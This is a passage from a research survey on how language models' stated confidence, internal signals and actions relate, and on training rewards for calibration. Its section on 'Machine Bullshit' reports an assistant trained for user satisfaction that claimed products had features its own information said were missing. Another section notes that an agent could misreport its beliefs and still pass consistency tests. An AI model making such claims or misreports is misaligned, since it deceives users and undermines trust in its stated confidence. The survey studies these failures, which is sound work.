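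The models also had information about their uncertainty that they weren't using. In a second condition, each model answered twice and declined to answer if its two answers disagreed. With a stated penalty of 1 point, this check raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.46 to 0.55. When the question didn't mention scoring and only accuracy counted, the same check lowered every model's score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

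### Training a model to follow the threshold

Penalties can also go into the training reward. A fixed penalty teaches only one confidence threshold, so researchers have tried training a single model on many stated thresholds. The model declined to answer equally often whatever the threshold was. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure mainly to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. When a group of responses contains only two different rewards, this division removes the size of the gap between them, so a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

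He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, where the penalties would otherwise have dominated training. They then tested Qwen3-4B on eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold increased from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. On competition mathematics, raising the threshold removed wrong answers much faster than right ones. The model evidently had usable information about how likely it was to be right, but a correctness-only reward had given it no incentive to use that information.

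The 81% accuracy is still below 90%, and the results were much worse on obscure facts. On a version of SimpleQA, the model's accuracy was on average 38 percentage points below the stated threshold, compared with 39 for a model trained only on correctness. The new training made the model decline more often, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable.

He and colleagues also connect their reward to the Brier score. Multiplying all the points by $1-t$ gives $1-t$ for a right answer and $-t$ for a wrong one, without changing when the model should answer. If a model answers at every threshold below its belief, the earlier calculation over all stakes applies here too, and twice the total score equals 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. This is the reward that Damani and colleagues give to models that state their confidence as a number.

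### How probability concentrates on one answer

Because correctness-only training doesn't penalise errors, it drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1. When several responses are right, any mixture of them earns the same reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates the case in arguing that the best policy puts all its probability on one right response. The pressure to settle on one comes from the way the model learns.

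Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simple model that chooses among a fixed set of answers and learns by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts its parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Let $p_i$ be the probability of answer $i$, and $a_i$ its reward minus the current average reward. Over training time $\tau$, the ratio between two answers changes according to

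$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

When two answers are equally good, the more likely one comes up more often and so gets reinforced more. Suppose two right answers start with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and a wrong answer has the remaining 0.4. The average reward is 0.6, so both right answers have $a = 0.4$. The right-hand side is $0.16 - 0.08 = 0.08$, so the first answer becomes more likely relative to the second. Under the equation, by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the right answers have reached about 88% and 11%. Their ratio has grown from 2:1 to about 8:1, although both earned the same reward. The drift slows as errors become rare, because both right answers then earn barely more than the average.

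A penalty for diverging from the reference model would work against this. Under the exponential tilt described for preference training, two answers with equal rewards keep the same ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model. But developers often omit that penalty when they reward only correctness.

Putting nearly all the probability on a right answer isn't overconfidence, but it can lead to overconfidence on new questions. Ma and colleagues point out that a network's probabilities change gradually as the question changes, whereas the right answer can change abruptly. Changing one number in a math problem, for example, may leave the model just as sure of its old answer, which is now wrong.

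The training algorithm can also raise confidence in wrong responses. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, based on the final answer. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* that this repeatedly concentrates probability on the tokens the model has sampled. If a solution is right, training reinforces all of it, including routine phrases and steps that didn't affect the answer. Wrong solutions contain many of the same phrases and steps, so their tokens become more probable too.

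Zhou and colleagues also blame *clipping*, which limits how much one round of training can change a token's probability, for example by at most 20% of its previous value. They argue that clipping cuts off strong downward pushes on wrong responses while letting upward pushes accumulate. However, the limits are equally wide in both directions, so it isn't obvious that clipping raises confidence by itself. Its effect on rare alternatives is clearer. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 80% can rise to 96% in one round, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%.

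Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and measured confidence by the average log-probability of a solution's tokens. During training, confidence rose close to its maximum for both correct and incorrect solutions.

### Measurements before and after training

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its step-by-step "thinking" mode switched off, on a mathematics dataset called DeepScaler. They tested it on AIME24, a set of difficult competition problems, sampling eight responses to each problem. Average confidence rose steadily during training, from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Confidence then varied too little to be much help in identifying the model's mistakes.

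Ma and colleagues measured overconfidence with *positive calibration error*, which is ECE restricted to groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. They chose this measure because ECE can fall when a model just becomes more accurate. Positive calibration error rose from 0.312 before training to 0.362 after. The rise is fairly small compared with the initial error, and the test covers only one model and one set of problems. They also don't specify whether the confidence in this test is a token probability or a number the model wrote, which matters for explaining the rise.

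*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO using a correctness-only reward, on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models answered commonsense multiple-choice questions or judged whether prompts were safe. For each kind of task, the researchers trained on 500 examples from one dataset and also tested on a second dataset. Confidence was the token probability of the final decision. The table averages the results across the three model sizes.

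| Dataset | Accuracy: before | Supervised | GRPO | ECE: before | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (used in training) | 75% | 76% | 80% | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| OpenBookQA (new) | 86% | 87% | 91% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| OpenAI Moderation (used in training) | 79% | 86% | 89% | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| XSTest (new) | 80% | 83% | 85% | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

GRPO gave the most accurate models on average, and supervised fine-tuning gave the best calibrated ones. GRPO models still had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the starting models in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of this drop to higher accuracy, because confidence stayed near 100%. The table supports this explanation. A model that is always almost certain has an ECE roughly equal to its error rate, and this is true of both the starting models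 and the GRPO models.

However, the models in this comparison differed in more than their training method. The supervised models gave their decision immediately, while the GRPO models reasoned first. Yaldiz and colleagues found that reasoning greatly affects the probability of the decision token. They sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models, and in 95% to almost 100% of the responses, that token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right.

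They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning, taken from another example, that supported a different answer. The decision changed in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision was again nearly certain. The final token's probability therefore shows how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, but is little evidence that the reasoning is sound. Suppose six out of ten reasoning attempts end in "safe" and four in "unsafe", each with a final probability of 0.99. Each response looks certain, but the model gives "safe" in only about 60% of attempts.

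Yaldiz and colleagues also tried adding log loss on the decision token while keeping the correctness reward for the rest of the response. The target was full confidence when the decision was right and equal probabilities for all options when it was wrong. ECE fell in all twelve combinations, by up to nine percentage points, with little change in accuracy in most of them. However, this loss is not a proper scoring rule, because it favors overconfidence. With two options and a decision that is right 70% of the time, the loss is smallest when the model gives that decision a probability of $0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85$.

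### Indifference and drift

A reward that does not depend on confidence would not consistently raise or lower it, and the results of Yaldiz and colleagues mostly fit this pattern. The models were nearly certain before training, and the reward did not correct them, which is an example of underdetermination. But their confidence was already so close to the maximum that the experiment could hardly have detected an upward push.

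The steady rise in confidence that Ma and colleagues measured needs another explanation. If they measured token probabilities, the reward itself is one explanation, since it favours concentrating probability on answers that score well. If they measured stated confidence, the reward must have raised it indirectly. Ma and colleagues show how this could happen. When right responses tend to express more confidence than wrong ones, reinforcing the right ones also reinforces the higher confidence.

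Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, with 90% stated confidence, and incorrectly the other half, with 70%. Its average confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 50%. If training raises accuracy to 75%, average confidence rises to 85%, even though the reward didn't depend on stated confidence.

Ma and colleagues conclude that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration when a model is overconfident. But they hold accuracy fixed when calculating the effect on calibration. In the example, accuracy rises to 75%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 30 points to 10. In general, if the confidence stated in right responses and in wrong responses stays the same, average confidence can't rise faster than accuracy on the question being trained. Overconfidence can still grow on other questions if the tendency to state high confidence carries over to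 them more than the gain in accuracy does. That would fit a rise in overconfidence on a separate set of competition problems.

The same drift can improve calibration when a model starts out underconfident, because concentrating probability on the most common answer would bring its confidence closer to its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues found such underconfidence in pre-trained models that reasoned through grade-school math problems.

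*CalibraRL* (2026) also provides evidence that the reward leaves information unused. It measured the confidence of a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. Accuracy tended to rise with confidence, but the expected calibration error was 0.318, and many wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8.

### How current frontier models score

Because developers rarely publish calibration results, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark to report a calibration score next to its main score. Kalai and colleagues would change the main score itself, and the two proposals are compatible.

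Independent tests of abstention are easier to find. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. In the October 2026 results, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. GPT-6 Astra led an earlier version of the list with 44.

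These scores are much higher than those from the benchmark's launch in November 2025, when Artificial Analysis found that the best models scored only slightly above 0. Scores rose even though the October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Whatever rewards developers now use, models have still gotten better at knowing facts, declining to guess, or both.

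Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that about 22% of its responses were wrong. Artificial Analysis defines the *hallucination rate* as wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. This rate was about 69% for Fable 5.1 and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The table shows the breakdown these figures imply, and how each model would score under other penalties if its answers stayed the same.

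| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |

Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon if only right answers count, but lower if each wrong answer loses 1 point or more. Fable 5.1 might have answered differently if it had been told that each wrong answer would lose 9 points.

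These results don't show that Gemini 4 Carbon has more accurate beliefs about what it knows. Suppose the two models knew the same facts and Fable 5.1 just answered more questions. It would then have been right on about 35% of the extra ones. It might have overestimated its chances on those questions, or estimated them correctly and guessed anyway. A test with one penalty can't distinguish between these explanations. The next step is to compare a model's actions with its stated confidence and with signals inside the network.

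## Whether stated confidence, internal signals and actions agree

A model's decision to answer or decline shows only whether its confidence is above or below a threshold. To learn more, researchers can ask the model for a number, train a probe on its activations, or give it decisions with different stakes. If a single confidence estimate produced all three results, they would agree. They agree fairly well in the strongest recent models and poorly in weak ones, but the probabilities that even strong models state omit some of the information their actions reveal.

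### How researchers obtain a stated confidence

Researchers usually ask a model for its confidence along with its answer. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tell the model to answer a question and then give an integer from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). Others ask afterwards. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model a question with its own earlier answer and has it pick, without any reasoning, one of ten phrases from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

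In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained models to express their uncertainty in words. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the stated confidence of models trained with RLHF could be better calibrated than their token probabilities. The models were still overconfident when simply asked for a number, as *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes. Asking models to state their confidence then became the standard way to get confidence estimates from commercial models, partly because it doesn't require access to token probabilities.

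But the number is itself a product of training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe a response as some reasoning $r$, an answer $a$ and a confidence $c$. The model samples all three from the same policy, so it "chooses" the confidence in the same way as it chooses any other text:

$$c \sim \pi(c \mid x, r, a),$$

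where $x$ is the question. Training that changes how the model writes can change this distribution too, whether or not anyone grades the number.

Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question in a mathematics dataset from three open-weight models, including Qwen3-8B. The models' stated confidences clustered at a few high values even when the answer was wrong, and fewer than 5% were below 0.5. The clustering persisted when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibration.

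### A few habitual numbers

Dai and Wang tested six models on general knowledge, grade-school mathematics and common misconceptions. The models could choose from 101 numbers but used only 15 to 28 of them.

| Model | Most common number | Share of responses with that number | Share with the three most common numbers | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 0.08 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 0.11 |
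| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 0.13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 0.17 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 on 68% of its responses, but only 79% of those were right. This 21-point gap contributes about 0.14 to the model's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so it could explain nearly all of the total ECE of 0.15. Stated confidence still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one (AUROC) ranged from 0.74 to 0.88.

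For every model tested, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' ratings stayed close to the top instead of spreading over the new range. On unusual scales such as 0 to 73, the models still tended to give round numbers. A belief about a question should not depend on the scale used to report it, so these ratings partly reflect a habit of writing certain numbers.

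Some of the lost detail is still in the output layer. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) replaces the sampled number with an average over the digits the model might have written, weighted by probability. Suppose a model will write a two-digit percentage ending in 5, with a 60% chance that it starts with 9 and a 40% chance that it starts with 8. Sampling gives either 95% or 85%, but the average is 91%. With Qwen3-32B, sampling produced at most 12 distinct values on any of four datasets, while averaging produced at least 630. To reach 98% accuracy on the answers they kept, users had to reject 39.7% of all answers with the sampled numbers but only 28.1% with the averages.

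### What probes find that the statement leaves out

A model's stated confidence can also be far from the token probability of its answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes tests in which average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above average token probability and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. The worst failures came when the model spread its probability over several answers and was often wrong, but still stated high confidence.

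Probes of a model's internal activations usually give more accurate confidence estimates than the model's own statements. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in a model trained to forecast events. The probe had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Events that the model gave a 0.93 probability happened 70% of the time, and those it gave 0.75 happened only 44% of the time. Below 0.5, the stated probabilities were nearly calibrated. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that the best probes beat stated confidence in all three domains it covers.

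These comparisons give the probe an advantage, because researchers train it on examples labelled right or wrong. Rescaling the stated numbers to fit the same labels would improve them too. Two results in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) suggest that this advantage doesn't fully explain the difference. The probe also ranked answers better, and a rescaling that keeps the stated numbers in the same order can't improve their ranking. And when the researchers trained the probe on one trivia dataset and tested it on another, its ECE stayed about the same, while that of the stated confidence more than doubled. On competition mathematics, however, the probe's probabilities were no longer calibrated, although it still ranked answers usefully.

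One possible explanation is that the network computes the confidence it will state separately from the information that predicts whether it is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trains two linear probes on a model's activations, one to predict its stated confidence and the other to predict its accuracy. The probes explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence and 55% of the variation in accuracy. Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the two directions were almost perpendicular at every layer, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Moving the activations along one direction would therefore hardly change the other probe's prediction.

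*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trains probes to detect whether a model is working from corrupted input, and stresses that detecting this state is different from predicting the model's behaviour. In the models it covers, stated confidence mostly separated plausible outputs from implausible ones and did not reflect how reliable the preceding steps were.

### Assertions after preference training

A model can also make a claim that its own estimate doesn't support. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech indifferent to truth. They tested Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters as shopping assistants, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. A customer asked for a product with a certain feature. The assistant's private information listed that feature as present, absent or unknown for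 the cheapest product. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter model claimed the feature was present.

| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed before RLHF | Claimed after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To compare these claims with the model's estimates, Liang and colleagues also gave it a multiple-choice question about the feature. They took the token probability of the answer as its internal belief $p$, and coded the claim to the customer as $y = 1$ for "true" and $y = 0$ for "false". Their *Bullshit Index* is

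$$1 - |r(p, y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. An index near 0 means that claims closely follow beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they are almost unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become much more confused about the truth, but had become less committed to reporting it.

The "internal belief" here is closer to behaviour than the name suggests. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) proves that when a model samples at temperature 1, the average token probability it gives an option at the point where it commits to a choice equals the share of runs in which it chooses that option. The index therefore compares what the model would answer in a quiz with what it tells a customer, and a disagreement between the two still matters, especially for the customer.

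The index also can't distinguish indifference to truth from a lower standard for making a claim. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly over ten values from 0.05 to 0.95. If it claims that a feature is present whenever its belief is above 0.5, the index is 0.13. If the threshold is 0.1 instead, the index is 0.48, although the belief still completely determines the claim. The table at least partly fits a lower standard, because the trained model still made the claim more often when the feature was present than when it was absent. Preference training may therefore have left the model's estimate mostly intact and lowered its threshold for making the claim.

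### Testing a stated probability against decisions

A stated probability matters most if the model also uses it to act. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose a test that doesn't require knowing what the model values. Let $\theta$ be 1 if a patient is ill and 0 if not, let $p$ be the probability of illness that the model states, and let $a$ be the action it takes when given the same patient's information in a separate conversation.

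*Sufficiency* requires that once we know the stated probability, the action tells us nothing more about whether the patient is ill. In symbols,

$$a \perp \theta \mid p, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \Pr(\theta = 1 \mid p, a) = \Pr(\theta = 1 \mid p).$$

Suppose a model states a 30% probability of illness for each of 100 patients, of whom 30 are ill. It diagnoses the illness in 20 patients, and 12 of those 20 are ill (60%), compared with 18 of the other 80 (22.5%). The diagnoses therefore draw on information that the stated 30% leaves out. If the model had chosen the 20 patients at random, both rates would have been about 30%. This test doesn't require the stated probability to be calibrated, so a model that states 30% when half of the patients are ill can still pass, as long as its diagnoses don't help to identify which patients are ill.

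*Monotonicity* requires that choices move in the right direction as the stated probability rises. With two actions, this just means that the model treats more often when it states a higher probability of illness. Yamin and colleagues allowed three actions: diagnosing the illness, ruling it out, or deferring the decision. Let $q_a(p)$ be the share of cases with stated probability $p$ in which the model takes action $a$, and let $d_a$ be how much more valuable that action is to the model if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. The condition is

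$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a \le \sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a \quad\text{whenever}\quad p < p'.$$

For example, $d_a$ could be 1 for diagnosing, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling out. If the model diagnoses 10% of the time, defers 40% and rules out 50% when it states a probability of 30%, the sum is 0.3. If it diagnoses 50% of the time, defers 30% and rules out 20% when it states 60%, the sum is 0.65. The sum rises with the stated probability, so the condition holds. Since nobody knows the model's real values, the test checks whether any choice of $d_a$ would make the sum rise this way.

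Yamin and colleagues prove that the choices pass both conditions exactly when some nearly rational agent could believe the stated probability and behave the same way. A nearly rational agent may choose partly at random, but generally favours options with higher expected utility.

They applied the test to four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and two involving children with fever or crying. Each task had 200 cases, and the models answered each case five times. All 16 combinations of model and task failed sufficiency. To measure the size of the failure, they predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability, then added the action as a predictor and checked how much the squared error fell.

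| Model | Average fall in error from adding the action | Tasks with clearly monotone choices | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6% | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 5% | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5% | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 2 of 4 | 1 |

In the remaining six combinations, the choices were compatible with monotonicity, but the data didn't show a clear rise. The stronger models' stated probabilities therefore captured most, but not all, of the information behind their decisions. Recalibrating the probabilities did not fix the failures of sufficiency.

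Rounding alone can cause a failure of sufficiency, even if the model isn't concealing what it believes. Suppose a model has beliefs of 0.86 and 0.94 about two groups of patients, states 90% for both, and treats when its belief is above 0.9. It then treats only the second group, so its action reveals which group a patient belongs to even though its stated confidence is the same for both. Random variation in the stated number has the same effect. Because models habitually state only a few different numbers, we should expect some failures of sufficiency even from a model that tries to report its belief.

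Passing wouldn't prove that the report is honest either. Yamin and colleagues note that an agent that chooses both its stated probabilities and its actions at random satisfies sufficiency, and that a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport and still pass both conditions. For yes-or-no events, neither condition changes if we replace every stated probability with another number and keep the order the same. A model that states 0.8 whenever it believes 0.4 could therefore pass as easily as one that states what it believes. State-dependent values cause the same problem for bets.

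### One hidden number behind sixteen responses

A single stated probability may be noisy, so Smolin and Wilder combine many responses. As described earlier, they put 16 requests about each case to each model and infer one hidden number $z$ that predicts the responses. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they assume that

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{yes} \mid z)}{\Pr(\text{no} \mid z)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}.$$

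The constant $\beta_j$ is positive, so a higher belief always makes "yes" more likely. The two constants together set the belief at which the model switches from "no" to "yes", and a larger $\beta_j$ makes the switch sharper. In strong models, the switch was close to a sharp threshold. Weak models also answered "yes" more often as $z$ rose, but only loosely. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

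For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other responses. For weak models, it recovered much less. The high figure is compatible with the universal failures in the clinical tasks, because the clinical test detects any extra information in the action, however small, while Smolin and Wilder measure how much of the behaviour the stated probability can predict. A stated probability can predict most behaviour without containing all the information behind it.

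The experiment also gives evidence about whether the stated probabilities are on the right scale, which the clinical test cannot check. Smolin and Wilder described the same decision in three ways: as an instruction to act above a certain probability, as penalties for the two kinds of mistake, and as a bet. For example, a threshold of one third is equivalent to penalizing a missed event twice as much as a false alarm, or to offering a bet that wins two points or loses one. If a model follows the instructions and its stated probabilities are on the right scale, it should switch to acting at one third in all three versions. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest. Weaker models switched at different points depending on the wording, and often required a higher probability to act when the decision was a bet.

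Critics who say language models have no coherent beliefs point to a model that gives an event a 60% chance but refuses a bet on it at two to one. The two responses may be unrelated, or they may depend on the same estimate, but the model requires a higher probability before betting than the payoffs justify. In the second case, the refusal is still a mistake if the payoffs are all that matter, but it is predictable. Smolin and Wilder's results favour the second explanation for many of the contradictions in less capable models. Such contradictions were much rarer in the most capable models.

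For strong models on these kinds of decisions, a single estimate does connect what they state with what they do, but their probabilities often break the rules of probability. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the chance that a patient was ill, then for the chance given each possible value of another attribute, such as a test result. The overall chance should equal the average of the separate chances, weighted by how likely each value is. The models' answers usually differed from this average by much more than a simple statistical model's did, and the models that acted most consistently with their stated probabilities did not always come closer to it.

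Smolin and Wilder also show that a model's belief may differ from one run to another. They had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case depended on which reasoning came before. A probability stated in one conversation and an action taken in another may therefore reflect different estimates, which may also explain failures of sufficiency.

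We can know how confident a model is without knowing why it acts as it does. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options, such as drugs that differed in efficacy, safety and two other attributes. A simple statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted about 80% of new ones. But when the models named the attribute that had mattered most, it matched the one inferred from their choices only 61% of the time, though naming one of the four at random would match just 25% of the time. Some of the mismatch may come from the statistical model, because the inferred attribute is itself an estimate.

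### A reward that changed actions more than beliefs

The research so far compares beliefs and actions in finished models. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) shows what happens to both when training rewards the action. The researchers studied agents that answer before they have enough evidence, and they call their method *reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs* (RLVB).

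In one task, the agent must find a red cylinder hidden under one of four cups. On each turn, it can lift a cup or end the game by naming the cup it thinks hides the cylinder. Before each action, it lists in writing the cups that could still hide the cylinder. Suppose it has lifted cup 1 and found a green cylinder, then lifted cup 3 and found nothing. The red cylinder is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4, so the agent should lift one of them before answering. The untrained models often wrote that both cups were possible and then named one anyway.

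The simulator contains the rules of the game, so it can calculate the *exact posterior*, meaning the correct probability of each answer given what the agent has seen. It starts from the initial probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule each time the agent sees something new. In the cups task, this means ruling out cups 1 and 3 and giving the other two a probability of one half each. A program called the teacher uses these probabilities to look ahead and value every possible action. The agent's reward depends on how strongly the teacher favours the action the agent took, and never on what the agent wrote about the possible cups.

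The table shows the reward for four possible turns after the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3.

| Cups the agent lists as possible | Action | Reward for the action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | Lift cup 2 | 0 |
| All | Lift cup 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | Name cup 4 | −7.42 |
| Only 4 | Name cup 4 | −7.42 |

The first two rows are an example of underdetermination. The agent that lists all the cups has ignored what it saw, but both it and the agent with the correct list lift cup 2 and get the same reward. In the last two rows, an agent that ignores a correct belief also gets the same reward as one that acts on a false belief. Training could reduce these mistakes either by correcting the false belief or by making the agent act on the correct one.

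Sin and colleagues trained three vision-language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on games of this kind and tested them on three benchmarks. They looked at turns on which the evidence was insufficient and the agent's own list still contained several answers. The untrained models answered on 3 to 68% of these turns, depending on the model and benchmark. After training, they answered on 0.1 to 2.2%. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on average.

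The stated beliefs improved less consistently. The table shows how often, before and after training, the agent's list contained exactly the answers that were still possible.

| Model | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 48% → 60% | 82% → 75% | 84% → 84% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 47% → 41% | 77% → 69% | 72% → 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48% → 46% | 76% → 71% | 74% → 86% |

HiddenGames contains new versions of the games used in training, including the cups task. Pro-Worlds contains unfamiliar visual puzzles, and RoboQuest contains household tasks for a simulated robot. RoboQuest has no exact posterior, so its figures come from a looser check by language models. Qwen3.5-4B's large gain on HiddenGames comes mostly from better formatting, because the share of lists the researchers could not read fell from 29.5% to 1.3%.

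The trained agents improved in one way that the overall figures don't show. Sin and colleagues also compared the agents in situations that both the trained and untrained versions reached, while several answers were still possible. In these situations, the trained agents' lists were exact more often in all nine comparisons, and they less often narrowed to a single answer too early. The reward gives a reason to expect this improvement, because an agent that wrongly believes only cup 4 is possible will tend to name it and lose a lot of reward, whereas an agent whose list is too long wastes at most a few turns. The trained agents also played for longer and so spent more turns in later situations, where their lists often still contained several answers after the evidence had ruled out all but one.

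Training still affected the list, even though the reward did not depend on it. Each update made the whole turn more or less likely, including the list, so lists that came before good actions became more common. A reward on actions can therefore shift a stated belief even when that belief isn't graded.

Sin and colleagues also tried rewarding the list in addition to the action. For Qwen3-VL-4B, with the same amount of training data, this raised the share of exactly correct lists on HiddenGames from 39% to 57%, but accuracy only from 35.3% to 35.9%. Two agents can therefore perform almost equally well while one states correct beliefs much more often. On RoboQuest, the extra reward lowered accuracy from 55.5% to 45.8%. When the researchers rewarded only the list, accuracy on HiddenGames was no better than before training.

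Unlike an ordinary outcome reward, this reward graded every turn, and calculating it required a simulator with known rules. An outcome reward would give the agent 1 for naming cup 4 if the cylinder happened to be there. On average, it would still favour lifting another cup, because guessing succeeds half the time, while waiting one turn makes success certain and brings only a small penalty for the delay. But the agent learns from individual games, in which lucky guesses earn full reward and careful searches sometimes fail. Training with an outcome reward lowered average accuracy by 1 point with one standard algorithm and by 5 points with another. Those agents did not write lists, so the experiment doesn't show whether an outcome reward would also have brought their actions into line with their stated beliefs.

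An earlier experiment suggests that less specialized rewards can help bring a model's actions in line with its reasoning. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly choose between buttons with unknown average payoffs. A good player has to try enough buttons to find the best one. Gemma 2 27B reasoned correctly about what to do 87% of the time, but 64% of its actions after correct reasoning repeated the best choice so far. Reinforcement learning on the payoffs narrowed this gap, although the models still explored too little.

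Making an agent act on its beliefs also makes errors in those beliefs more likely to lead to wrong answers. After RLVB training, the share of games that ended in a wrong answer despite sufficient evidence rose from 2–4% to 10–15%. On the cups task and similar tabletop games, most of these wrong answers occurred because the agent had misread what it saw and removed the true answer from its list.

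## Rewarding the stated probability with a scoring rule

When training rewards only right answers or good actions, nothing in the reward pulls a model's stated confidence towards the truth. An obvious remedy is to grade the number as well. Damani and colleagues call their version *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, writes an answer, discusses how sure it is, and then writes a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer and sets $a = 1$ if it is right and $a = 0$ if it is wrong. The reward is

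$$a - (q-a)^2,$$

which is the correctness-only reward minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. A model that claims to be certain therefore gains a full point when it is right and loses one when it is wrong.

### The best confidence and the best answer

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

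$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The stated confidence affects only the last term, so the best report is $q = p$, which earns $p^2$. For an answer that is 70% likely to be right, stating 100% earns 0.40 on average and stating 70% earns 0.49. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the answer most likely to be right still earns the most.

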